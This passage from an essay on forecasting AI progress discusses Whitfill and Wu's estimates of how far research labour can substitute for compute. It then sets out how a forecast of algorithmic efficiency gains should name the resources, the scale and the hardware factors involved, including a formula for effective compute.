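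Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied one of the bottlenecks that Tadepalli leaves out. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how easily AI laboratories can replace research compute with research labour, a quantity economists call the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a lack of compute. When it is 0, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

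Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily research labor can substitute for compute depends on how they count compute. Their basic model uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which implies that AI researchers could keep accelerating progress on existing chips. Their second model accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest training runs and gives an elasticity of about 0. Under that model, a laboratory that can run only ten such experiments a year would gain little from AI researchers who propose a thousand.

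Scale-dependent gains make the second model more relevant. If small tests reliably identified the best methods, researchers could run thousands of them on the same chips. But when a method's value appears only in large runs, each test uses a substantial part of the available compute. Still, Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and they plan randomised experiments to measure the elasticity more directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats labour, experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks, which seems safer than relying on one measure of compute.

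### What a forecaster should specify

A claim that algorithms improve threefold a year is incomplete unless it specifies which resource they save. In a public competition that Hernandez and Brown describe, the cost of training a network to match ResNet-50 fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold, over a longer period. The drop in cost also reflected cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and code that used the chips more fully.

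The forecaster should also name the reference algorithm and the amount of compute at which the gain applies, and say how fast compute will grow. If the forecast concerns time or money, it needs the type of chip, the number format and the cost of adapting the code. A formula can keep these parts separate:

effective compute = budget × peak FLOP per dollar × share of peak reached × algorithmic gain at that scale

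The formula should have a separate term for the share of a chip's peak performance that code reaches, because rewriting code for a new chip, as with FlashAttention-3, mostly restores a share that the old code had lost. A forecaster who also counts the rewrite as an algorithmic gain counts part of the chip's speedup twice.

A complete forecast might predict that new methods will cut the training FLOP needed to match a named 2026 model, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, to a third each year if the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year. It might add that the B200 GPU-hours needed to match that model will fall by a factor of only 2.5 a year, and that adapting the code to the next chip will take six months. Other researchers could then check each part separately.
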